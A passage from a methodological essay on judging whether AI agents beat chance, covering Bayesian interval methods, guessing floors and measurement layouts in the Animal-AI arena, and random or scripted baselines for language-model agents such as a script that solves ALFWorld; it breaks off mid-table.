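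Trained agents in Animal-AI could easily produce the same pattern if each follows its own fixed route. The beta-binomial can describe this pattern, unlike a task effect shared by all agents.

Two later studies support the approach. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compared several statistical models of agents' success rates, and the best was a hierarchical beta-binomial with tasks grouped by benchmark. Adding a level for subject area made the fit slightly worse. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with simple intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. Methods that ignored the structure of the data gave biased estimates. One kind of bootstrap accounted for the structure, but its estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times as sensitive to the amount of data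 as the hierarchical model's.

### The average random agent or a new one

"Better than random agents" can mean better than the average random agent in the group, or better than another random agent the researcher might have built. The difference between these two standards is large if the random agents vary a lot.

The five invented random agents from the section on building random agents had pass rates of 1%, 3%, 8%, 1% and 2%, and the tested agent passed 18 of 300 episodes (6%). On the log-odds scale, the random agents' pass rates have a standard deviation of about 0.9, and the tested agent leads their average by about 1.05 (95% interval roughly 0.6 to 1.5), so it clearly beats that average.

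But the tested agent has only about an 80% chance of beating a new random agent from the same group. One of the original five random agents already beat it. Running more episodes would not raise the 80% much, since it mainly reflects how much the random agents differ from one another.

If the five agents are a sample from a wider group, they give only an uncertain estimate of that group's average. Allowing for this uncertainty widens the interval for the lead enough to include zero, unless the prior for the group's spread is fairly tight. A paper that reports a lead over "the random group" should state whether it means the agents in the study or the wider group.

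### Supporting a claim of "no better than chance"

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that an agent is at chance. With 5 passes in 40, the interval also included a lead of 18 points. To support a claim of no difference, the analyst needs a region of practical equivalence, a range around zero where differences are too small to matter. If the whole HDI lies inside the region, the agent is at chance for practical purposes. If the whole HDI lies outside, the agent differs from chance by an amount that matters. Otherwise, the result is undecided.

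The table applies a region of −3 to +3 percentage points, using the same random agents as before (66 passes in 1,000):

| Tested agent passes | 95% HDI of the difference, in points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 40 | −2.1 to 18.3 | Undecided |
| 28 of 400 | −2.4 to 3.5 | Undecided |
| 70 of 1,000 | −1.8 to 2.6 | At chance, for practical purposes |
| 50 of 400 | 2.4 to 9.6 | Undecided |
| 125 of 1,000 | 3.3 to 8.5 | Better than chance |

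An agent with 28 passes in 400 and one with 70 in 1,000 both pass 7% of the time, but only the larger sample supports a claim that the agent is equivalent to chance. The agent with 50 passes in 400 is almost certainly better than chance, but may beat it by less than 3 percentage points.

The analyst has to choose the equivalence region before seeing the results and justify its size, because a wide enough region would make any agent count as equivalent to chance. Three percentage points is almost half of a 6.6% chance level, which would be too wide for a study of rare successes. One sensible guide is how much the random agents differ from each other, since a lead smaller than that could come from a slightly different way of moving.

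*AgentAssay* (2026) uses a similar rule to check whether a new version of an AI agent has become worse. It computes the probability that the new pass rate is below the old one by more than a set margin. The new version fails if this probability is high and passes if it is low, and otherwise the result is inconclusive. The same calculation can compare an agent with chance. The agent with 50 passes in 400 has about a 95% probability of beating chance by more than 3 percentage points, and the one with 5 in 40 has about an 80% probability.

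Luettgau and colleagues use a less safe rule. They treat two models as equivalent if the narrower HDI lies entirely within the wider one. In the example with 5 passes in 40, the random agents' HDI is 5.2% to 8.3% and the tested agent's is 4.7% to 24.9%, so they would count as equivalent, even though there is a 94% probability that the tested agent is better. This happens only because the tested agent has so few episodes that its interval is very wide.

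The analyst should compute the difference between the agent and chance directly rather than check whether their intervals overlap. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference only when two intervals don't overlap, but this can miss real differences. An agent with 40 passes in 400 has an HDI of 7.3% to 13.2%, which overlaps the random agents' interval, even though the HDI of the difference is 0.2 to 6.9 points, which excludes zero. Arawjo also warns that judging overlap by eye does not show which system is better.

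### Objections to the method

With little data, the result of a Bayesian analysis can depend on the prior, as critics often object. Suppose a sceptic expects the tested agent to be at chance and uses a Beta(2, 28) prior, which has a mean of 6.7%. With 5 passes in 40, the estimated lead falls from 7.6 points to 3.3. With 50 passes in 400, it falls only from 6.0 to 5.4, and the HDI still excludes zero. An analyst can answer the objection by showing the results under several reasonable priors. If the conclusions differ, the study needs more episodes.

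Supporters of these methods disagree about which prior to use. Bowyer and colleagues prefer uniform priors, so that the data alone determine the interval. In their simulations, the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the normal approximation, even when models were usually very good or very bad, which a uniform prior doesn't anticipate. Luettgau and colleagues reply that it is often unreasonable to treat all performance levels as equally likely when the analyst knows how hard the test is. Their argument is convincing for a task with a measured chance level of 3%, since few analysts would expect an untested agent to pass half the time.

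Another objection is that the cut-offs are arbitrary. Nothing important changes between 94% and 95%, or between a lead of 2.9 points and one of 3.1. Any rule that turns a continuous quantity into a verdict has this problem. Setting the cut-offs in advance prevents analysts from choosing the ones that suit them, and reporting the interval and the probability lets readers apply their own.

A more serious complaint is that checking whether an HDI excludes zero is just a significance test. This is nearly true with a uniform prior and a reasonable number of episodes, because the interval is then close to an ordinary confidence interval. An agent at chance would therefore be declared different about 5% of the time. An analyst who keeps adding episodes until the interval excludes zero will make this mistake much more often. *Don't Pass@k* suggests a better rule, stopping when the interval reaches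 a width set in advance.

The same complaint applies to studies with many comparisons. Luettgau and colleagues are only partly right that estimating everything together in a hierarchical model removes the need for correction. Partial pooling makes false alarms rarer by moving extreme estimates towards the group average. But if each agent has a wide prior of its own, there is no pooling, and 84 comparisons will produce about as many false alarms as 84 uncorrected tests. A region of practical equivalence helps in both cases, because an interval has to lie entirely outside the region, not just exclude zero.

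### What to check in a published analysis

The paper should state the full model and every prior, and explain the choices, as *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019) advises. Priors on the log-odds scale need particular care, because a wide one concentrates probability near pass rates of 0% and 100%, even though it looks vague. For example, a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 gives a 65% probability that the pass rate is below 1% or above 99%. Analysts can catch this by simulating pass rates from the priors before they fit the model.

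The paper should also show that the computation worked. Hierarchical models rarely have an exact solution, so software explores the posterior with several chains, each of which takes thousands of small random steps. If the chains settle in different places, the results are unreliable. Luettgau and colleagues run four chains and look at three numbers:

- R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and should be very close to 1.
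- The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give the same precision. They recommend at least as many as the number of draws in one chain.
- Divergences are steps where the calculation became inaccurate, and there should be few or none.

The paper should also report failures. In *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026), one simulated dataset still failed these checks after a second attempt, and a table note states that the summary uses the other 99.

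Chains can converge even when the model is wrong, so the last check is to simulate new data from the fitted model and compare them with the real data. For example, the random agents had 25 runs on each of the 126 chick tests and a pass rate of 3.08%. If all the tests were equally difficult, about 58 would have no passes, and almost none would have five or more. If the real data had 100 tests with no passes and several with ten, a model without task effects would be clearly wrong, and its intervals would be too narrow. The analyst would need to add task effects, or use a beta-binomial, and repeat the check. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* includes a simple version, plotting the observed success rate on each benchmark beside the rate its model predicts. Averages are the easiest feature of the data to match, so a comparison with random agents should also look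 at the number of tests with no passes and the spread between seeds.

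## Estimating a capability when some successes are luck

An agent that beats chance may have very little of the capability under test or a great deal of it. To find out how much, researchers vary how much of the capability the task demands and look at where the agent starts to fail.

Suppose a reward stays hidden for 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds, with equal numbers of tasks at each delay. One agent, the coin-flipper, passes half the tasks at every delay. Another, the tracker, passes nearly all the tasks with short delays and almost none with long ones. The last column shows the tracker's results with some added luck, which is explained below.

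| Time hidden | Coin-flipper | Tracker | Tracker with a 6.65% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| 3 seconds | 50% | 88% | 89% |
| 5 seconds | 50% | 50% | 53% |
| 7 seconds | 50% | 12% | 18% |
| 9 seconds | 50% | 2% | 8% |

Without the added luck, both agents pass half of the tasks overall. The tracker's results locate its capability at a delay of about 5 seconds and support a prediction that it would fail at 15 seconds. The coin-flipper's results don't locate its capability, because it may not know where the reward is and reach it half the time by some other route, or it may track the reward perfectly and then fall off a ramp in half of its episodes.

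### A formula with a guessing floor

The tracker's column follows a formula from item response theory, a set of statistical models that psychologists use to score tests. The probability of passing is logistic(ability − demand), where logistic(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). Ability has the same units as demand, here seconds, and an agent passes half of the tasks whose demand equals its ability.

This formula predicts almost no passes when the demand is far above the ability, but luck produces some passes at any demand. A guessing floor *c* allows for them:

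*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × logistic(ability − demand)

An agent can pass through ability or, when its ability isn't enough, by luck with probability *c*. In a multiple-choice exam, *c* might be the nominal chance of guessing correctly. In an arena, it should be estimated from random agents, which passed 6.65% of the hidden-cup tests in the object-permanence study. For a tracker with an ability of 5 seconds facing a delay of 7 seconds, the logistic part, which is the probability of passing through ability, is 0.119. Its overall probability of passing is therefore *P* = 0.0665 + 0.9335 × 0.119, or about 18%.

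The floor matters most when an analyst works backwards from a pass rate to an ability. Suppose a random agent passes 6.65% of tasks with a 7-second delay. Without a floor, the formula estimates its ability at 4.4 seconds. If the delay were 9 seconds and the pass rate were the same, the estimate would be 6.4 seconds, so a harder test would make the same luck look like a greater capability. With the floor, the logistic part has to be zero, and the data provide no evidence that the agent has any ability.

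Random agents' pass rates differ so much between task types that each type needs its own *c*. In the cup tests, nominal chance would be a bad substitute for the random agents' pass rate, because the formula could then never predict a pass rate below one third, however low an agent's ability, and most of the agents in that study passed less often than that.

The formula also assumes that when an agent does not solve a test by ability, it is as likely as a random agent to pass by luck. It therefore cannot reproduce the results of the five trained agents in that study that never passed a hidden-cup test.

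### Measurement layouts

In a hidden-ball task, an agent has to see the ball, remember where it went and reach it. A measurement layout is a Bayesian network that links such demands to the agent's capabilities, biases and noise, and so to its probability of success. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues introduced the method in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. Item response theory normally estimates each question's difficulty from many people's answers, so the estimates can change when new people or questions are added. A layout instead takes its demands from the tasks themselves, such as the distance to the reward, so researchers can fit it to one agent at a time.

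The simpler of their two layouts covers 69 navigation tasks from the original Animal-AI competition:

```
navigation  = logistic(navigation_ability
                       - distance * (1 + behind / 2)
                       + bias * side)
vision      = logistic(visual_ability - smallness)
performance = navigation * vision
P           = (1 - noise) * performance + noise * v
```

Here `behind` is 0 for a reward in front of the agent, 0.5 for one at its side and 1 for one behind it, so a reward behind the agent counts as 1.5 times as far away. `side` is −1 for left, 0 for centre and 1 for right, and `smallness` is higher for smaller rewards. The model multiplies the sub-performances because neither can make up for the other. For example, good eyesight doesn't help an agent that can't move. The last line mixes the result with a constant, *v*, which is one minus the agent's average pass rate.

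One competition entry, Juohmaru, passed 54% of these tasks, so its *v* is 0.46. Its estimated navigation ability was 2.50 on a scale from 0 to 5.3, its visual ability 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1.9, and its noise 0.26. For a reward straight ahead at distance 1 with a smallness of 0.5, navigation is logistic(1.5) = 0.82 and vision is logistic(0.42) = 0.60, which gives a performance of 0.49. Mixing in the noise gives *P* = 0.74 × 0.49 + 0.26 × 0.46, or about 48%. If the same reward is behind the agent at distance 4, performance drops to 0.02 and *P* to 13%, of which 12 points come from the noise term.

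The layout for object permanence has seven capabilities: object permanence, memory, vision, moving on flat ground, and coping with ramps, platforms and death zones. Ramps, platforms and death zones affect the prediction only in tasks that contain them. In the main text, the demand on object permanence is the number of possible hiding places multiplied by the number of seconds the reward is hidden, so 3 places and 4 seconds make a demand of 12, and the scale ends at 48.4. The appendix always uses the maximum of 4 seconds, so only the number of places changes the demand. The layout then multiplies the result by the memory performance, since an agent can't search for a hidden reward it has forgotten.

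### What the noise parameter measures

The noise parameter, which covers results that capability and demand don't explain, works like a guessing floor only for agents that pass about half of their tasks. This is because of how Burden and colleagues define *v*. For an agent that passes 3% of tasks, *v* is 0.97, so the noise term represents a process that passes nearly every task, and a small amount of it is enough to explain a few lucky passes.

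If luck produces all of an agent's passes, its performance is zero and its pass rate equals noise × *v*. The noise parameter should therefore equal the pass rate divided by one minus the pass rate. Three simulated agents without any capability show that the published estimates follow this rule closely:

| Simulated agent | Passes | *v* | Noise if every pass is luck | Published noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
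| Passes each task with probability 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Passes each task with probability 10% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Imitation of a random walker | 3% | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Every one of the random walker's passes was luck, but someone who took noise to mean the share of an agent's results due to luck would conclude that luck played almost no part in its results.

The object-permanence estimates are more informative, but only if the reader looks at their spread. The agent that passed half of its tasks at random got a mean of 13, and the other two got means of 13 and 12, all with standard deviations of 12. An agent built to pass every cup and chick task but no grid task, where there can be many more hiding places, also got a mean of 12, but with a standard deviation of only 0.34. Its results change sharply at a particular demand, so the layout can locate the change,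 as with the tracker.

The estimates for the two random agents are uncertain for different reasons. With noise at 0.98, the capabilities barely affect the predictions for the 50% agent, so they can't be inferred from its results. The 10% agent fails nearly everywhere, and because the layout multiplies its parts, a single part near zero is enough to explain the failures. In the fit, a low navigation estimate of 7.6 on a scale of 56 accounts for most of them, and object permanence remains uncertain.

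The layout can't represent a high pass rate as luck. An agent that passed 60% of its tasks by luck alone would need a noise parameter of 1.5, and the maximum is 1. Another simulated agent passed every task with probability 90%, and its mean estimated object permanence was 50, the same as for an agent that never failed. (Both means are slightly above the printed maximum of 48.4, so the fitted model must differ a little from the printed one.) Such a high estimate is reasonable if the agent's failures are occasional slips, but the layout would produce the same estimate on a test so easy that random agents also pass 90% of it.

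A floor measured from random agents doesn't depend on the tested agent's pass rate. It can also vary between tasks, whereas the layout has one noise value for all of them. This matters because luck depends on some demands, such as the distance to the reward. Under the layout, a pass rate that falls with distance counts as evidence of some navigation ability. But random agents' pass rate on the same tasks also falls with distance, so a floor measured from them accounts for the pattern.

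A random-agent baseline can't entirely replace a noise term, though. If an agent tracks a reward perfectly but slips in a tenth of its episodes, the estimate needs a term for those slips, which can't be derived from random agents' results.

### Tests on real and simulated agents

Burden and colleagues first fitted the simpler layout to 68 competition entries whose design they didn't know. The method distinguished agents with similar scores. One entry, Juohmaru, passed less often when rewards were smaller, further away or behind it. Another, sparklemotion, passed 36% of the tasks, but its passes had little to do with distance. The method estimated its navigation ability at only 0.40, with a noise of 0.31.

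The bias estimates are less reliable. The two opposite biases mentioned earlier, 1.14 and −0.78, have standard deviations of 0.76 and 0.98. The prior had a standard deviation of 1, so the data added almost nothing about the second entry's bias, and that entry may have none. To find out, the reward would have to be clearly to one side in most of the 69 tasks.

To test the predictions, the team held out a fifth of the tasks, fitted the layout to the rest and repeated this 15 times. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. For entries that passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks, the layout's predictions beat those based only on the agent's overall pass rate. Entries outside that range nearly always pass or nearly always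 fail, which leaves little to predict.

Nobody knows the true abilities of the competition entries, so the team also simulated 30 agents. One group of authors wrote the rules for how each agent performed, for example that an agent with object permanence passes 95% of tasks but only 10% of those with a ramp. The other group tried to work out each agent's profile from its results on 2,188 tasks, without seeing the rules. They described about 75% of the agents correctly, including most of those with object permanence and one specific weakness.

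The layout also predicted held-out results better than the overall pass rate did for 21 of the 30 agents, equally well for four and worse for five. For the agent with the ramp weakness, the Brier score was 0.060 for the layout and 0.240 for the pass rate. For the agent that passed half of its tasks at random, both scores were 0.250, because its results had no pattern to predict beyond the average.

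An explanation could predict an agent's results well and still be wrong. One agent passed the navigation tasks and all the cup tasks but failed everything else. The layout had no variable for task type, and the cup tests were the only hidden-object tests without platforms, so the blind group concluded that the agent was bad at platforms and low in object permanence. The Brier score for this agent was 0.012, the best of all 30. Because platforms and task type varied together in these tests, the wrong explanation predicted the failures as well as the right one would have. Including some cup tests with platforms would have exposed the mistake.

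### Agents that imitate object permanence

Two of the simulated agents were "fraudsters" that went to the place where they had last seen the reward. The blind group concluded that both had object permanence. Both agents had a capability estimate of 50, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.4, and noise of 0.00, so they looked just like the agent that passed everything.

A noise term could not have accounted for the two agents' successes, because those successes were not random. Their rule works in every cup and grid test, however long the reward is hidden and however many places there are to search, so they passed at all levels of demand, as an agent with strong object permanence would. A baseline from random agents would not have helped either, because the two agents passed 99% and 94% of their tasks, far more than luck could explain.

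The rule fails in some chick tests because the reward changes direction during the blackout and an agent that follows the rule ends up in a death zone. Only 36 of the 586 hidden-object tests were chick tests, so failing some of them barely changed the agents' overall results. Burden and colleagues suggest giving such tests more weight when an agent does well on the others.

Adding the missing demand to the layout would probably work better than reweighting. The analyst could mark every task in which the reward ends up somewhere other than where it was last visible, and estimate a separate ability to cope with this. A few of these tasks would then be enough, because an agent that normally passes 95% of the time has about a 3 in 10 million chance of failing five independent tasks in a row by accident. The data already contained the evidence against the two imitators, but the layout had no variable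 to connect their failures.

Swapping the cups in the shell game also distinguishes this rule from tracking. A new test may still have its own shortcut, so a designer should first write down the rival rules and simulate them to check that they fail.

*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose tests this way. Its simulated agents plan one, two or three steps ahead in a puzzle shaped like a branching tree, where each click reveals a reward for a small penalty. For each candidate tree, the researchers simulate all three kinds of agent and calculate how much the behaviour should reduce uncertainty about which kind produced it. The shallowest tree, with two levels, revealed almost nothing, and the analysis identified the right kind of agent a third of the time, as often as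 guessing would. With five levels and five attempts per agent, it identified all three.

Increasing the difficulty didn't always help. With six levels, the expected information gain was slightly higher than with five, but the same analysis identified only two of the three kinds. A researcher could apply the method to hidden-ball tasks by simulating one agent that tracks the ball and another that goes to where it was last visible, then keeping the layouts on which their results differ most.

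### Abilities that cannot be below zero

In a measurement layout, an HDI that excludes zero is almost no evidence that an agent has any object permanence. Abilities have a lower limit of zero, so every value drawn from the posterior is positive, and the probability that the ability is above zero is 100% for any agent, even one that never moves. The lower end of the HDI can only come very close to zero.

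Eleven of the competition entries passed 26% of their tasks and received almost identical estimates of navigation ability, with means of about 0.36 and standard deviations of about 0.31. An HDI for such an entry would run from just above zero to roughly 1. In the later object-permanence study, random agents passed 34% of the basic tasks, which were similar but not identical to the competition's. The eleven entries may therefore have passed their tasks by luck alone.

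An ability of zero does not correspond to chance in these formulas. When ability and demand are both zero, the logistic function gives 50%, so an agent with no ability in either navigation or vision would have a performance of 25% for the closest and largest possible reward, before any noise.

The analyst should fit the same layout to random agents and compare their abilities with the tested agent's, bearing in mind that the difference can be negative. This comparison has a weakness too, because the estimates for random agents are so uncertain. The agent that passed every cup and chick task had an estimated object permanence of 12 ± 0.34, and the imitation random walker had 12 ± 12, so the average difference is zero. This doesn't mean that the walker is as good at finding hidden rewards, because it failed too often for its results to reveal its object permanence.

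The analyst can avoid this problem by also comparing predicted pass rates. For each posterior draw, the fitted layouts give the probability that each agent would pass the tests with a hidden reward. The agent that solves cup and chick tasks would pass close to 100% of these tests, and the random walker a few per cent. If an agent's estimated ability and predicted pass rate both overlap with those of random agents, its positive ability estimate is not evidence of a capability.

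### Later profiles of cooperation and work

Later studies have applied layouts to groups of agents and to language models. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed a contest based on Melting Pot, a set of simulated games in which agents have to get on with unfamiliar partners. The entries played 51 new scenarios, and most entries played each scenario 80 times. The organisers had marked which forms of cooperation each scenario required, such as following a convention or returning favours, and the analysis used seven of these requirements.

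The layout's predicted score is the product of seven factors between 0 and 1, one for each demand. If a demand is present, its factor is the entry's ability to meet it. If it is absent, the factor is a "base chance" that is the same for all seven demands. The predicted score with no demands present is therefore the base chance raised to the seventh power, although Tešić and colleagues describe the base chance itself as the probability of success in that case. One entry had a base chance of 0.853 (94% HDI 0.846 to 0.859) and another 0.780 (0.769 to 0.790), which give predicted scores of 0.33 and 0.18 when none of the seven demands is present.

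The base chance comes from the tested entry's own results, not from a random agent's pass rate, and a high value probably reflects general competence. Higher-scoring entries tended to have a higher base chance, while some lower-scoring ones were better at following conventions and returning favours. Ability estimates differed widely. For returning favours, one entry's estimate was 0.42 (94% HDI 0.38 to 0.45) and another's was 0.83 (0.76 to 0.91). The winner used hand-written rules tailored to the particular games. A high score in the contest was therefore weak evidence of cooperation.

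In most cases, the layouts predicted held-out scores better than each entry's average did, but two standard machine-learning methods did slightly better than the layouts. For some entries, all of the methods predicted poorly. Tešić and colleagues drew profiles only for entries where the layout explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores, which is a sensible precaution, though the threshold is low.

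Some of the 94% HDIs in the previous section come from the Concordia contest for language-model agents, which was designed to prevent the same problem. Smith and colleagues chose scenarios, such as haggling and organising collective action among workers, in which an agent should do well only if it finds and uses opportunities for mutual gain. Contestants submitted only the code around the language model, so nobody could win by paying for a stronger one. The final scenarios were new to the contestants, which made tailored rules less useful than in Melting Pot. The agents were moderately successful at negotiating but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms.

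Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, profiled six language models from Google and OpenAI on 19,535 test items. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the six models profiled, rated how much each item demanded of abilities such as planning, memory and object permanence, on a scale from 0 to 5. The success formula has no guessing floor, although some of the items are multiple-choice. A program that guesses among four options passes 25% of the time, and a plain logistic formula then places its ability 1.1 units below the demand level of the items it is tested on. Its estimated ability would be 2.9 on level 4 items and −0.1 on level 1 items.

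The published profiles have 95% HDIs, and some differences between models are far larger than the intervals. For planning and simulating actions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 (standard deviation 0.34), while the next best model scored 2.37. Oddly, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overall accuracy of the six models (45%) but by far the highest object permanence score (1.58), while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy (73%) but scored only 0.27. The HDIs for these two object permanence scores would not overlap, but an HDI includes only the uncertainty that the statistical model accounts for. If the demand ratings are poor or a floor is missing, the true uncertainty is larger.

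To check the method, Prunty and colleagues simulated 20 agents with known abilities and tried to estimate those abilities. The correlation between true and estimated values was at least 0.76 for each of the eight abilities. The simulation used the same formula as the analysis, so it shows that the method works if the formula is right. The team left testing the method against performance on real tasks to future work.

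Fitting each agent separately also caused a problem in the simulation. The formula includes an intercept, a constant that raises or lowers the agent's chances on every item. Adding one unit to all of an agent's abilities and subtracting one from its intercept leaves every prediction unchanged. With a separate intercept for each agent, the analysis recovered the relative strengths of an agent's abilities well, but its estimates of agents' overall levels correlated only 0.12 with the true levels. With one intercept shared by all agents, the correlation was 0.98. The shared intercept makes the levels comparable within a study, but it doesn't show how they compare with luck.

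### Fitting random and tested agents together

Random agents could provide that reference point, but none of these studies used them as a baseline for a fitted layout. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues ran real random agents but did not fit a layout. Burden and colleagues included an imitation random walker, but only as another agent to profile. The later studies estimated ability without using random agents to set a floor. Prunty and colleagues propose a joint model of many agents as a next step, but their proposal does not include random agents.

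A joint model would need only a few more lines than a layout. In this sketch, *j* is a type of task and *i* is a tested agent:

```
random_passes[j]  ~ Binomial(random_runs[j], floor[j])

skill[i, j]       = product of the layout's sub-performances
success[i, j]     = (1 - slips[i]) * skill[i, j]
P[i, j]           = floor[j] + (1 - floor[j]) * success[i, j]
pass[i, j]        ~ Bernoulli(P[i, j])
```

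The random agents' results determine the floor for each type of task, and any uncertainty about the floor carries over to the estimate of the tested agent's abilities. The `slips` parameter covers only failures by an agent that has the necessary skill, so unlike the noise parameter, it can't account for lucky passes. If a tested agent passes 12.5% of the hidden-cup tests, the floor of 6.65% leaves a success rate of about 6% for the layout to explain. If the agent passes only 6.65%, there is nothing left to explain, whatever its results on other tasks.

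The analyst must still choose whether the floor represents the whole cohort of random agents or only the strongest. More variable random agents would need the hierarchical model described earlier, and agents that do worse than the floor would need a further term for harmful habits. The sketch also has too many unknowns for a small study. If every task has the same demand, the analyst can't tell an agent with low skill from one that slips often.

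Adding a floor for luck would not remove successes that come from shortcuts. The heuristic agent passed 48.57% of the hidden-object chick tests, where the random agents' rate was 3.08%. Correcting for luck lowers its success rate only to about 47%. Unless the layout includes a demand that defeats the agent's rule for going round walls, anyone using the model would attribute that 47% to object permanence.

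## Random and scripted baselines for language-model agents

A language model acts by writing text, which a program turns into moves. The general rules for building a random agent still apply, but the text interface changes what counts as an action, what information the agent gets and how many episodes a researcher can run.

A single command from a language model can stand for many basic actions. In Animal-AI, for example, one command can turn the agent 90 degrees or move it across the arena. Random commands therefore produce long straight runs, which random basic actions almost never produce, so each interface needs its own chance level.

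Some environments also list the permitted actions at every step. In a text game, a random agent needs such a list because random strings of letters almost never form a valid command. But the list can reveal part of the answer. If "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears only when the cabinet contains a bowl, an agent can find the bowl without reading the cabinet's description.

Language models are also expensive to run, so a study may have only a dozen episodes per condition. A random agent makes no model calls and can play thousands. Nearly all the uncertainty about the difference between their scores then comes from the small number of episodes the tested model played, and extra random episodes can't reduce it.

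### A random agent that writes commands

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, connected language models to Animal-AI through three commands. `Go` moves the agent up to 35 units forwards or backwards, `Turn` rotates it by up to 360 degrees either way, and `Think` lets the model reason in writing without moving. The model sends a short script, waits for it to finish and then receives one new image. It can send at most 30 scripts per episode, and the prompt asks it not to combine `Go` and `Turn` in the same turn. A random agent for this interface could work like this:

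```
repeat until the episode ends or 30 scripts have been sent:
    draw Go or Turn
    if Go:    draw a whole number from -35 to 35, except 0
    if Turn:  draw a whole number from -360 to 360, except 0
    send the command
```

The limit of 30 commands matters because a random agent with unlimited commands would get more tries than the tested model. The ranges are harder to choose. With the full range, the average move is 18 units, nearly half the width of the arena, and half of the moves go backwards. But the tested models' prompt describes moves of 1 to 20 units and warns against turns of less than 25 degrees, so the cohort should include a random agent that follows this advice. Another could draw its commands from the tested model's log on other tasks.

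The researcher must also decide how to treat invalid actions. A random agent that draws from the permitted commands never produces one, but a language model may misspell a command or leave out a bracket. *Mini-Psych-Agent* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adapts psychological experiments for language models and ends the episode after an invalid reply. One of its tasks has 84 trials, so a model that made a formatting error in 1% of its replies would fail to finish 57% of episodes, however good its other choices were.

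*RuleSmith* (2026), which uses language models to test whether strategy games are fair, replaces an invalid action with a legal one. The replacement is to attack if possible, and otherwise to gather resources, move or pass, in that order. This order is itself a simple strategy, so even a model that wrote only nonsense would follow it. Running a player whose replies are all invalid would measure how well the replacement rule performs on its own.

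If the claim is that a system completes tasks, invalid replies should count as failures. If the claim is about how well the model chooses, the researcher should report how often replies are invalid and compare the valid replies with random choices among the valid options.

### Language models in Animal-AI

Mecattaf and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were leading models in 2024, on 40 tasks from the Animal-AI testbed. They used four tasks from each of the testbed's ten levels and gave each model three attempts at each task, for a total of 12 trials per model at each level. They compared the models with children aged six to ten and with the ten best entries in the original competition, using results on the same tasks.

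The models passed some tasks at the two easiest levels, which involve finding visible food and choosing between rewards. They occasionally passed tasks at three other levels, including object permanence. The children did better at every level, and no model did better than the competition entries. At four levels, the models did about as well as those entries, but the pass rates were so low that the tasks could hardly have revealed a difference.

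The study had no random agent, so it can't show which of the low pass rates were above chance. The table shows how much a few passes in 12 independent trials would mean at different chance levels. The last column gives the smallest number of passes that a random agent would reach less than 5% of the time.

| Chance level | Probability of at least 1 pass in 12 | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 5% | 1 |
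| 3% | 31% | 2 |
| 6.65% | 56% | 3 |
| 34% | 99% | 8 |

The last two chance levels come from the random agents in the object-permanence study, on the hidden-cup tests and basic tasks. Those agents used a different interface, so the figures are only examples.

One pass in 12 shows that an agent can complete the task with these commands, but it is evidence of more than luck only if the chance level is below about 0.4%. With a uniform prior, the 95% highest-density interval (HDI) for the model's true pass rate runs from 0.5% to 32%, which includes most chance levels one might expect in this arena. Zero passes would also be inconclusive, since the HDI would still extend to 21%.

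The 12 trials are also not independent. The researchers set temperature, which controls the randomness of the models' output, to zero, although the replies still varied somewhat. So three passes at one level could be one task passed three times. If the intraclass correlation were 0.5, the 12 trials would be worth about 6 independent ones. Testing 12 different tasks once each would have been more informative and cost about the same.

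Failures are also hard to interpret. Mecattaf and colleagues saw models line up almost correctly with a reward and then narrowly miss it. Models also received no images while a script was running, so a model could turn 180 degrees past a reward without seeing it, whereas the children and the competition entries could correct their course at every step. Adding an example of a solved level to the prompt made no notable difference at the three easiest levels. Control tasks with visible rewards at matching distances would help measure how many failures were due to steering.

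These models are now far behind the best ones. In the shell-game tests of Ye and colleagues, two leading models of 2026 can usually follow a hidden ball through five swaps. That test requires no steering, so it doesn't measure how well the same models would do in an arena, but the 2024 results are not evidence of what current models know about hidden objects.

### A script that solves ALFWorld

ALFWorld is a set of text games about household tasks, such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. At each step, the agent receives a description of what is in front of it and a list of permitted actions. One of the best agents trained on these games is a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, trained with the reinforcement learning method GiGPO. It solves 91.8% of the 134 "unseen" games, which are set in rooms that were not in the training games. ALFWorld's own hand-written expert,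 which has access to hidden information about the game, solves 90.3%.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, tested how much of this success requires reading. They wrote a script called Patrol, which works as follows:

1. Count how often each kind of object lay in each kind of place in the training games.
2. Visit the places in that order, starting with the most likely, and open any that are closed.
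3. At each stop, check one fact: whether the object is there.
4. Once the object is found, follow a fixed recipe for the type of task, such as take, clean and put down.

To clean a bowl, for example, the script goes to cabinets 6, 5 and 4, finds a bowl in the last of these and finishes in ten steps. It solved all 134 unseen games, in 9.7 steps on average, and 138 of 140 games set in familiar rooms. In one of its two failures, a ladle was on a dining table that came after 27 cabinets in the search order, and the script ran out of steps.

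A second version of Patrol ignored the descriptions and checked only whether the list of permitted actions included taking the object. It also solved all the unseen games. Chen and Chen then added decoys so that the list included this action at every stop, and the second version's score fell to 18.7%. The version that used the descriptions still scored 100%.

They put the trained agent through similar changes:

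| Condition | Trained 7B agent, unseen games solved |
|---|---|
| Normal game | 91.8% |
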